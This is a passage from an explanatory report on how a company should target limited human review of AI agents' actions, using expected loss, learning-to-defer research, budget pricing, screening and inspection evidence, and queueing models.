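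The proof is short. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected reward of the best action when the probabilities are *b*, and let *a* be the action that the machine would choose before anyone asks the person. By definition,

value of consulting = average of *V*(*b* after the answer) − *V*(*b* before)

Nobody can expect in advance that an answer will move the probabilities in a particular direction, so the probabilities after the answer average out to those before it. The expected reward of sticking with *a*, averaged over the possible answers, is therefore the same as before. That reward is *V*(*b* before), because *a* was the best choice then. Substituting it gives

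value of consulting = average of (*V*(*b* after the answer) − reward of *a* after the answer)

The term in brackets is the boundary regret. In the example with a 10% chance of error, the reviewer flags 12.5% of actions, and 64% of those are wrong. Allowing a flagged action would cost $64 on average and blocking it would cost $7.20, so the regret is $56.80. When the reviewer raises no flag, allowing the action remains the best choice and the regret is zero. The average regret over all reviewed actions is 12.5% of $56.80, which is $7.10 again.

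A person can know a great deal that the machine does not and still add no value, if their answers don't change which action is best. In one simulation by Shah and colleagues, the person's answers improved the predictions more than in any of the other simulations, but the same safe action was best whatever the person said, so the value of consulting them was always zero.

### An experiment with chest X-rays

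Shah and colleagues then tested whether ranking cases by this value makes better use of scarce reviews. They used 500 chest X-rays, an existing image classifier and the recorded judgments of five radiologists on five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. This gave 25 *reader-task pairs*, each combining one radiologist with one condition. For each pair, they treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the correct answer for an image. They used about 350 images per pair for evaluation.

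For each pair, a ranking rule selected 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the images for review, using only information available before the review. A statistical model then combined the radiologist's answer with the classifier's probability and selected the action with the highest expected reward. For the other images, the classifier's decision stood.

The experiment used three reward schemes. Under *equal rewards*, a correct decision earned one point whether or not the patient had the condition, so treating earned more on average when the probability of the condition was above 1/2. Under *disease first*, correctly treating a sick patient earned five points and correctly leaving a healthy one untreated earned one, which lowered that threshold to 1/6. *Healthy patients first* reversed those rewards and raised the threshold to 5/6.

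The table shows the average points gained over no review, per 100 images. "Value" ranks images by expected boundary regret, "distance" by how close the classifier's probability is to the decision boundary, and "uncertainty" by how unsure the classifier is. "Predictive gain" ranks them by how much the radiologist's answer should improve the prediction, regardless of rewards. "Learned" uses a model trained to recognise images where the radiologist's answer leads to a better decision.

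| Scheme | Share reviewed | Value | Distance | Uncertainty | Predictive gain | Learned | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| | 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| | 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| | 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 20.2 |
| Disease first | 5% | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| | 10% | 10.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
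| | 20% | 19.1 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 10.9 |
| | 50% | 41.1 | 41.6 | 29.6 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 26.6 |
| Healthy first | 5% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | 20% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under equal rewards, ranking by value beat every other rule at every budget. With half the images reviewed, it beat ranking by distance in all 25 pairs. When the rewards put disease first, the two rules nearly tied. Distance is much easier to calculate because it needs only the classifier's probability and the rewards. Ranking by value also needs a model of what the radiologist will say and how much that should change the probability. A company without good records of its reviewers could start with distance and lose little.

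When the scheme put healthy patients first, no rule helped much. The classifier rarely gave a probability near 5/6, and a radiologist's answer rarely moved a probability across that threshold. Even choosing the images with hindsight would have gained only 0.7 points per 100. Shah and colleagues also looked at the tenth of images on which the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most, and under this scheme the disagreement did not change the best decision for 97.4% of them. A company that sends cases to people because two judgments conflict could likewise waste most of its reviews.

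The learned rule did badly under equal rewards mainly because of its model type. Replacing the model with a small decision tree closed 80–91% of the gap to ranking by value. Both versions learned from only 280 images at a time, and Shah and colleagues accept that a more flexible learner with enough data could find the same ranking.

Using the wrong rewards did more damage. When Shah and colleagues ranked images as if rewards were equal but scored the results using rewards that prioritized disease, the average reward at a 20% budget fell from 0.96 to 0.89 points per image. At budgets up to 20%, the two rankings selected no images in common. If a company misjudges the relative harm of missed errors and false rejections, its reviewers may review entirely the wrong cases. Badly calibrated probabilities also distort the scores. In one simulation, multiplying or dividing the classifier's odds by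 about 2.7 gave a positive score to roughly half of the cases in which a review was worth nothing.

The experiment replayed old judgments, so it did not test how people behave when a system picks their cases. The classifier was also weak. Under equal rewards, each randomly chosen review gained about 0.4 points, so the classifier alone must have been wrong on roughly two images in five. A company whose agents get 3% of refunds wrong is unlikely to see gains this large because it has far fewer errors to find.

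### From the reject option to learning to defer

Computer scientists were studying when a machine should hand over a decision long before AI agents existed. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer, an ability now called the *reject option*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of rejecting. If a mistake costs $1 and a rejection costs 10 cents, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

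*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class works better. By the same logic, a company whose scorer is overconfident about refunds but not about payments could set a different threshold for each.

The fixed cost of a rejection is 10 cents whether the expert who receives the case will settle it easily or do no better than the machine. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri began training a predictor and a rejection rule together in 2016, and Madras and colleagues added the human expert's decisions to the cost in 2018. The result was *learning to defer*, or training a system to choose, case by case, between deciding itself and passing the case to a person.

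Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when all mistakes cost the same and asking the expert is free:

defer if the probability that the machine's best answer is right ≤ the probability that the expert is right

The newer rule reduces to Chow's rule when the expected loss from deferring is the same for every case. Mozannar and Sontag showed that the obvious way to apply the newer rule can fail. That method trains the machine as usual, estimates separately how often the expert is right, and compares the two. In their example, an expert judges the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the machine can learn only simple patterns. A machine trained on all the cases has to fit both groups and fits neither, but one trained together with the deferral rule can specialise in the smaller group because the larger one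 goes to the expert.

Their training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each past case, training raises the probability of the right answer, and also the probability of deferring if the expert got that case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule. With a limited model, it may not. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that loss functions in this family can miss a perfect division of work even when the model could represent one. The method needs a record of the expert's decisions alongside the correct answers, which many companies don't keep for their reviewers. It also doesn't limit how many cases the expert receives, although some later versions do.

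### Why the most uncertain case can be the wrong one to send

Many systems send people the cases where the AI is least confident. This is often more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people and an AI system judged whether statements were factually correct. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and people alone were right less often. When people judged only the statements on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, which removed about one error in eight. The study attributes this gain to the AI's confidence being fairly well calibrated and to people's accuracy falling less than the AI's on the statements that were hard for the AI.

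Reviewing the cases the machine is least sure about gains nothing if people struggle with the same cases. Suppose wrongly approving a refund is as bad as wrongly refusing one, and the machine is 60% sure about one refund and 80% sure about another. The reviewer has no extra evidence on the first and would also be right 60% of the time. On the second, the reviewer can look up a warehouse scan and be right 99% of the time, so review raises the chance of a correct decision by 19 percentage points, compared with zero for the first. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) found this effect in data. Sending people the cases with the most uncertain predictions beat both full automation and human effort alone, but predicting the machine's errors and the person's errors separately did better still.

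Uncertainty is also a poor guide when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. An action is most uncertain when it has a 50% chance of being wrong. In the example with losses of $100 and $20, reviewing such an action was worth nothing, while reviewing one with a 16.7% chance of being wrong was worth $12.50. In the X-ray experiment, ranking by uncertainty and ranking by distance from the boundary gave identical results under equal rewards, because the boundary then lies at 1/2, where uncertainty is greatest. When the rewards put disease first, ranking by uncertainty gained 14.9 points per 100 images at a 20% budget, and ranking by distance gained 18.9.

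Sending the most uncertain cases to people is the right choice if the machine is well calibrated, the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, all cases have similar stakes and take similar time to review, and people are about equally accurate on all of them. With agent actions, the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful and the stakes are rarely similar. A large payment with a 2% chance of being wrong is far less uncertain than a $20 edit with a 40% chance, but the company should send the payment to a reviewer first.

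### Whether the person adds anything

All these calculations assume that people have knowledge the machine lacks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption across 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

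On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people and AI together were right 69% of the time, so adding people lowered accuracy by four percentage points. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people and AI together were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

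Newer evidence mostly points the same way. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022–23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

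These averages should worry a company that has people approve everything as a formality, but they don't mean that selective review is useless. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. With a review budget, people instead see only the cases where they are most likely to help.

Measures such as accuracy can also hide the value of a review. Suppose the example company's refund reviewers stop 70% of wrong refunds and 5% of right ones. A wrong refund costs the company $200, and stopping a right one costs $10. If the reviewers checked every refund, about 94% of decisions would be correct, compared with 97% if the company paid them all. But each review would still avoid about $3.70 of loss on average. The ratio test gives the same answer, since these reviewers stop wrong refunds 14 times as often as right ones and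 need to do so only 1.6 times as often. The company should measure both rates on the refunds it actually sends to reviewers.

A person helps most when their mistakes differ from the machine's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) mathematically models rules that combine a person's and an AI's answers according to how confident each is. If the correlation between their errors is above a certain limit, no such rule can be more accurate than the better of the two. The paper's simple formula for that limit holds only when both are right about half the time, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is right 97% of the time. The result also doesn't cover cases where the person and the AI reach a new answer through discussion.

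The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a case where people and AI did make different errors. Across more than 40,000 diagnoses of written case descriptions, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone. The best results came from groups with several people and several models, which would use up a review budget quickly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that different errors help only if there is a way to exploit them, such as a rule for whose answer to trust on which case.

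Giving people a different part of the job may be more practical. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain the correlation. A reviewer who rereads the same invoice as the agent will tend to miss the same forgery, while one who phones the supplier on a number already on file gets evidence the agent never had. If the call raised the detection rate for payments to new payees from 60% to 90%, each review would be worth $180 instead of $120.

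## Dividing the budget between kinds of action

For the example company, reviewing an edit is worth 16 cents, a refund $4.20 and a payment $120. The company has 1,200 reviewer minutes a day and has to choose the set of reviews that avoids the most loss in that time.

### Ranking by value per minute

Mathematicians call this a *knapsack problem*, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose review *i* has value *v*ᵢ and takes *t*ᵢ minutes, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the company does the review and 0 if it does not. With a budget of *T* minutes, the problem is:

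maximise the sum of *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, while keeping the sum of *t*ᵢ*x*ᵢ at or below *T*

The usual method is to sort the reviews by value per minute and work down the list until the time runs out. Sorting by value alone would favour long reviews too much. A contract review that takes an hour and avoids $150 in losses would rank above a payment review that avoids $120, but reviewers could check five payments in that hour and avoid $600.

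Ranking by value per minute can fail when single reviews are large compared with the budget. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes and three possible reviews. One takes 40 minutes and is worth $100, and the other two take 30 minutes each and are worth $70 each. The 40-minute review has the highest value per minute, but neither of the others fits in the 20 minutes left after it. The two shorter reviews together are worth $140. The shortfall from ranking this way is at most the value of the first review that does not fit, so it hardly matters when each review is a tiny part of the budget, as in the example company, where the longest review takes 12 of the 1,200 minutes.

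The value per minute is $0.08 for edits, $1.40 for refunds and $10 for payments. The company should therefore review all 50 payments, which takes 600 minutes, and spend the other 600 minutes on 200 refunds. The table compares this plan with alternatives that use the same 1,200 minutes.

| How the company divides its minutes | Edits reviewed | Refunds reviewed | Payments reviewed | Loss avoided a day |
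|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, in proportion to volume | 428 | 104 | 3 | $827 |
| All on refunds | 0 | 400 | 0 | $1,680 |
| Equally between the three kinds | 200 | 133 | 33 | $4,551 |
| By value per minute | 0 | 200 | 50 | $6,840 |
| By value per minute, with a risk score for refunds | 0 | 200 | 50 | $9,360 |

Reviewing a payment avoids seven times as much loss per minute as reviewing a refund. Refunds have the largest total expected harm, at $11,700 a day, but that harm is spread over 1,950 refunds, so putting every reviewer on them would be a mistake.

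In the last row, a risk score is used to select 200 refunds with a 12% error rate, compared with 3% for refunds in general. Each of these reviews is worth 12% × $200 × 70% = $16.80, so the 200 reviews avoid $3,360 in losses, compared with $840 if the refunds were chosen at random. Using the score saves an extra $2,520 a day with no more reviewer time. The company would have to hire six more reviewers to save as much by reviewing more randomly chosen refunds.

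### The price of a reviewer minute

The *price of a reviewer minute* is the loss that one more minute of review would avoid when the company allocates its review budget optimally. Without the risk score, an extra minute would go to refunds, so the price is $1.40. An extra hour would cover 20 refunds and avoid $84 in losses.

The price also comes out of a standard method for solving problems with a limit, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Instead of forbidding the company to exceed its budget, the method charges it *λ* dollars for every minute it uses and credits it with *λ* dollars for every minute in the budget. The company then maximises:

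*λT* + the sum of (*v*ᵢ − *λt*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ

The company can now decide on each review separately. A review is worth doing if its value *v*ᵢ is greater than its charge *λt*ᵢ, or equivalently if its value per minute is greater than *λ*. If *λ* is too low, the chosen reviews take more than *T* minutes, and if it is too high, some minutes go unused. The right *λ*, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the one at which the chosen reviews just fill the budget. At $1.40 a minute, every payment is worth reviewing and no edit is. Refunds break even, so the company reviews as many of them as it has time for after the payments.

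This also proves that the plan is the best one. No plan within the budget can avoid more loss than *λT* plus the sum of the surpluses, *v*ᵢ − *λt*ᵢ, of all reviews with a positive surplus. Here *λT* is $1,680, and the 50 payments each have a surplus of $120 − $16.80 = $103.20, for a total of $5,160. The upper limit is therefore $6,840, which is the loss the plan avoids.

The price falls as the budget grows:

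| Review budget a day | Reviewers | Where an extra minute goes | Price of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 minutes | Fewer than 2 | Payments | $10.00 |
| 600 to 6,450 minutes | 2 to 21.5 | Refunds | $1.40 |
| 6,450 to 22,450 minutes | 21.5 to 75 | Edits | $0.08 |

A company can use the price to decide whether to hire. A fifth reviewer would avoid 300 × $1.40 = $420 of loss a day. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, the company should keep hiring until people review nearly every refund. At that cost, it should never hire anyone to review edits, because that reviewer would avoid only $24 of loss a day.

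The price also lets separate teams make consistent choices without merging their lists. Each team reviews an action only if the review avoids at least $1.40 in losses for every minute it takes, or $14 for a ten-minute review. If a better display cut the payment review from 12 minutes to 9 without lowering the detection rate, it would free 150 minutes a day, worth $210 at this price.

A good risk score can lower the value of an extra minute of review even as it raises the total loss avoided. Once reviewers have checked the 200 riskiest refunds, about 2% of the other 1,750 are wrong, and checking those at random avoids about $0.92 of loss a minute. A fifth reviewer who did this would avoid $276 a day, which would no longer cover the $300 cost of hiring one. If the score could also rank the remaining refunds, checking the next ones on the list would avoid more than $0.92 a minute, and a fifth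 reviewer might still be worth hiring.

### All, none or part of a kind

Without a risk score, all reviews of the same kind of action have the same value. The best plan is then to review every action of a kind or none of them, except for the one kind on which the minutes run out. Reviewing only some actions of a kind makes sense when some are riskier than others, as with the scored refunds. It can also make sense when errors spread from one unreviewed action to another.

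Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of this second case. Let *a* be the share of actions that agents take without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm of an unreviewed action on its own. The number *β* measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Then:

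average cost per action = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

If errors do not spread, *β* is zero and the cost changes at a constant rate as *a* rises. The company should review everything if *h* is greater than *c*, and nothing if it is smaller. If errors do spread, each additional unreviewed action does more harm than the one before. The cost is lowest where its slope, −*c* + *h* + 2*βha*, equals zero, which gives:

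best unreviewed share = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*)

A result below 0 means that people should review everything, and a result above 1 means that they should review nothing. With *β* = 1.5, the formula gives these answers:

| Harm as a share of review cost | Result of the formula | Share of actions to review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.33 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 22% |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 92% |
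| 1 or more | 0 or less | All |

Two statements in the book don't fit its formula. The book gives 0.78 as the best unreviewed share when harm is a third of the review cost, but the formula gives 0.78 when the ratio is 0.3. At a ratio of one third, people should review a third of the actions rather than about a fifth. The book also states that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors spread. By the formula, it is worthwhile if the harm *h* is less than *c* / (1 + 2*β*), which is a quarter of the review cost *c* when *β* is 1.5.

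For a company with a fixed budget, the cost of a review is the time it takes multiplied by the price of a minute. A two-minute review of a routine edit costs $2.80, but the edit's expected harm is only 20 cents. Reviewing some of the edits would be worth the cost only if *β* were above 6.5. At that level, leaving every edit unreviewed would make the average edit 7.5 times as harmful as it would be on its own.

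Most edits won't spread errors that strongly, but a few might. The price-list edit described earlier has an expected harm of $40. At an 80% detection rate, reviewing it is worth $32, or $16 a minute, a higher rate than for a payment review. The company should treat edits like this as a separate kind of action and review all of them, rather than review a random share of all edits.

The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, and Darapaneni and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. There is some evidence that agents' errors persist. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure usually came much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those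 cases no agent acted on it. Reviewing an agent's early plan may therefore avoid more harm than reviewing a late step. However, an AI model annotated the runs. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often an error disappears harmlessly or what value *β* should have.

### Evidence that targeting works

Some of the best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In standard European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify the mammograms that needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI.

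In the AI-supported group described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The system also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

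| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 readings | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings and had a 29% higher detection rate, without a significant rise in false positives. Finding more cancers does not prove that screening improved, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. A stricter test is the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that the interval-cancer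 rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's aim, but did not show that the rate fell, because the confidence interval includes 1.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. The AI system also marked suspicious spots on the riskier mammograms, and these marks may explain many of the extra cancers found. The saving in readings came from giving most mammograms only one reader. Other studies have found smaller gains in detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a 4% rise in a study where AI replaced one of two radiologists and a 14% rise in a Korean study where AI supported a single reader. The designs differ too much to average the results meaningfully. Every woman in MASAI still had at least one human reader,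 while the example company's best plan leaves more than 97% of actions unreviewed.

Workplace safety inspections are closer to the company's situation. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. One OSHA programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to a research summary published by the foundation Arnold Ventures. Because OSHA chose some of the inspections at random, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) could measure their effect in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

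Johnson and his co-authors then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted reduction in injuries. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. They explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that OSHA tends to rely on past injury records, which may not reflect current hazards.

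Based on this result, a company that can predict harm but doesn't know how its detection rate varies between actions may lose little by ranking them by expected harm per minute. But the result is an estimate from past inspections, and OSHA has not tried the new targeting in the field. An inspection can also make a workplace safer for years, while a review usually affects one action.

Targeting can work within a single case as well. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI model scored all ten, and a rule chose which ones also needed a human judgment. For each aspect, the rule multiplies two quantities:

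- how much human judgments vary in ways that the AI's scores do not predict
- how strongly that unexplained variation predicts the paper's final score

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, whose reviewers score papers from 1 to 10. With human judgments on three aspects, the predicted average score for a paper was off by 0.475 points. The error was 0.481 points with human judgments on all ten aspects and about 0.70 with none. These figures are for one AI model, but two others gave similar results. Choosing two or three aspects at random increased the error by 0.08 to 0.17 points. Choosing the two aspects on which the AI and the reviewers were likely to disagree most was also much worse than using the rule.

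The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list would therefore have worked just as well. A company might likewise get most of the value of a long review from a short checklist. But an AI model extracted the "human" judgments in this test from old reviews, so the results probably look better than they would with real reviewers.

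Tan and colleagues also don't claim that reviewers would save 70% of their time, because they would still have to read the whole paper. Many agent actions also require a reviewer to read the context, however little there is to check. If opening a customer's account takes two minutes and checking each refund takes one, two refunds for the same customer take four minutes to review together and six to review separately, so the company should rank them as one four-minute review.

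### Matching actions to reviewers

So far we have assumed that any reviewer can do any review equally well. In practice, one reviewer may know suppliers and another payroll. Sending each action to the reviewer most likely to judge it correctly doesn't work if one reviewer is best at everything, because that reviewer would get all the work.

Suppose a payment to a foreign supplier and a change to payroll each have an expected harm of $200, and two reviewers, Ana and Ben, have time to review one action each. Ana detects 90% of wrong supplier payments and 80% of wrong payroll changes. Ben detects 85% and 40%. If Ana reviews the supplier payment and Ben the payroll change, they avoid $180 + $80 = $260 of expected harm. If they swap, they avoid $160 + $170 = $330. Ana should review the payroll change, even though she is better at both, because Ben is nearly as good as she is at supplier payments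 and far worse at payroll.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, automated this kind of assignment for fraud checks. Their method, DeCCaF, has three parts. One model estimates whether a case is fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly, and it can learn this from past cases that only one analyst decided. A solver then looks at a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, and finds the assignment that:

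- maximises the sum of the chosen decision-makers' probabilities of being right, giving more weight to costly mistakes
- gives each case to exactly one analyst or to the machine
- keeps each analyst within a limit, which can change from one batch to the next

In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. Alves and colleagues generated the simulated analysts' errors from a formula, so real analysts' errors may be harder to predict. They also had the machine decide only about a tenth of the cases, so the tests show how to divide work among people but not how much to automate.

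When each reviewer has a separate time limit, the value of an extra minute can differ between reviewers. If only Ana can check payroll changes reliably, an extra minute of her time may be worth several times as much as one of Ben's, and the company would gain more from training Ben in payroll than from hiring another generalist.

DeCCaF treats the number of cases as fixed, but a company that runs agents can change it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

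### Choosing an agent by the review it needs

Some organisations set a required level of reliability instead of a fixed budget, then look for the least review that achieves it. That amount depends on how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and equally accurate agents can differ greatly in this.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers below a chosen level of confidence would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand. The reliability of the combination is:

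share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, where guessing would give 50%. By the formula, about 84% of the answers that Sonnet 5 kept were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

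At 1,000 questions a day and ten minutes per review, that difference would save 960 minutes a day, more than three of the example company's reviewers could provide. A company choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as how accurate it is.

The exact percentages depend on the method. Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed answers right. They chose each confidence threshold on half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and required strong statistical evidence that the target was met. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 therefore ended up well above 76%, at an estimated 86% and 83% respectively. Some systems used so few confidence levels that there were few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every answer to a person.

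### When money is the wrong measure

Ranking by money favours losses that are large, easy to measure and borne by the company. If an agent wrongly refuses a $15 refund, the customer bears the loss, and the company's accounts may show a gain. Decisions about customers who rarely complain will also seem to need less review, because the company seldom hears about the mistakes. Such cases can rank at the bottom every day.

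Darapaneni and his co-authors argue that any assessment of this kind already involves a choice about whose welfare counts, and that this choice usually gives all the weight to efficiency. They propose making the weights explicit and giving some weight to the people who are worst off. The example company could do this by counting a $15 loss to a poor customer as, say, $150. It could also set a *minimum quota*, which reserves some reviews for a group or kind of action regardless of the ranking.

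The price of a minute shows what a quota costs:

cost of a quota = minutes reserved × (price of a minute − value per minute of the reserved reviews)

Suppose 400 of the 8,000 daily edits change a customer's address. A mistake costs the company $20, but the customer may miss a delivery of medicine. If the company reserves 120 minutes a day to review 60 of these edits, it gives up 120 × ($1.40 − $0.08) = $158 of avoided loss, or 2.3% of the $6,840. Without a quota, the company could justify these reviews only if it valued the harm from a wrong address change at about $350 instead of $20. Managers can debate that figure more easily than a general appeal to fairness.

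Quotas get much more expensive after the first 600 minutes, which come from refund reviews. Any more would come from payment reviews, at a cost of $10 a minute. A small quota also gives limited protection, since reviewing 60 of the 400 address changes would catch about one error every two days, while about four occur each day. Asking customers to confirm each change might protect them better without using reviewer time.

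Tan and colleagues measured the effect of a quota in their peer-review test. Their rule never chose ethics for human judgment because fewer than 4% of the old reviews discussed it, which left almost no variation to learn from. Requiring a human judgment on ethics for every paper added one question per paper and otherwise changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points. That is a small addition if reviewers have time for a fourth question, but if they can answer only three, ethics would displace one of the three most informative aspects.

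Some quotas are mandatory. Darapaneni and his co-authors point to decisions with legal effects on a person, which European data protection law may not allow a machine to make alone. The company has to set aside minutes for these cases and for random audits before it ranks anything else. If the required reviews took 300 of the 1,200 minutes and avoided no financial loss, the company would check 100 fewer refunds and lose $420 more a day. That is also the most it should pay per day for a fifth reviewer to make up the time.

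## Ordering the queue when waiting does harm

In the best plan for the example company, reviewers spend all 1,200 minutes of the day on 50 payments and 200 refunds. The plan treats the day as one block of time, but actions arrive unevenly, and delays do harm. A payment stuck at an approval gate can hold up a shipment, and a wrong refund that has already gone out gets harder to recover with each hour. The company therefore needs rules for which waiting action a reviewer takes next, when the queue is too long to add to, and what happens to actions that nobody reaches in time.

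### Why waits grow before reviewers run out of time

The *arrival rate* is the number of actions that join the queue in an hour. The *service rate* is the number a reviewer can finish in an hour of steady work. Dividing the arrival rate by the service rate gives the *utilisation*, the share of time the reviewer is busy.

A reviewer who takes three minutes per refund has a service rate of 20 an hour. If 18 refunds arrived each hour at exactly equal intervals and every review took exactly three minutes, no refund would ever wait. In practice refunds arrive in bunches and some reviews run long, and a reviewer can't save the idle minutes of a quiet spell for the next rush. The simplest model of this has one reviewer, arrivals at random moments, and review times that vary widely around their average. In that model:

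average wait = utilisation / (service rate − arrival rate)

| Refunds arriving an hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes | 3.2 |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 8.1 |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 18.1 |

Three more refunds an hour make the average wait almost five times as long. If each minute a customer waits costs the company 10 cents, a 27-minute wait costs $2.70, less than the $4.20 that reviewing an average refund is worth. A 57-minute wait costs $5.70, so the company would do better to pay the refund without reviewing it.

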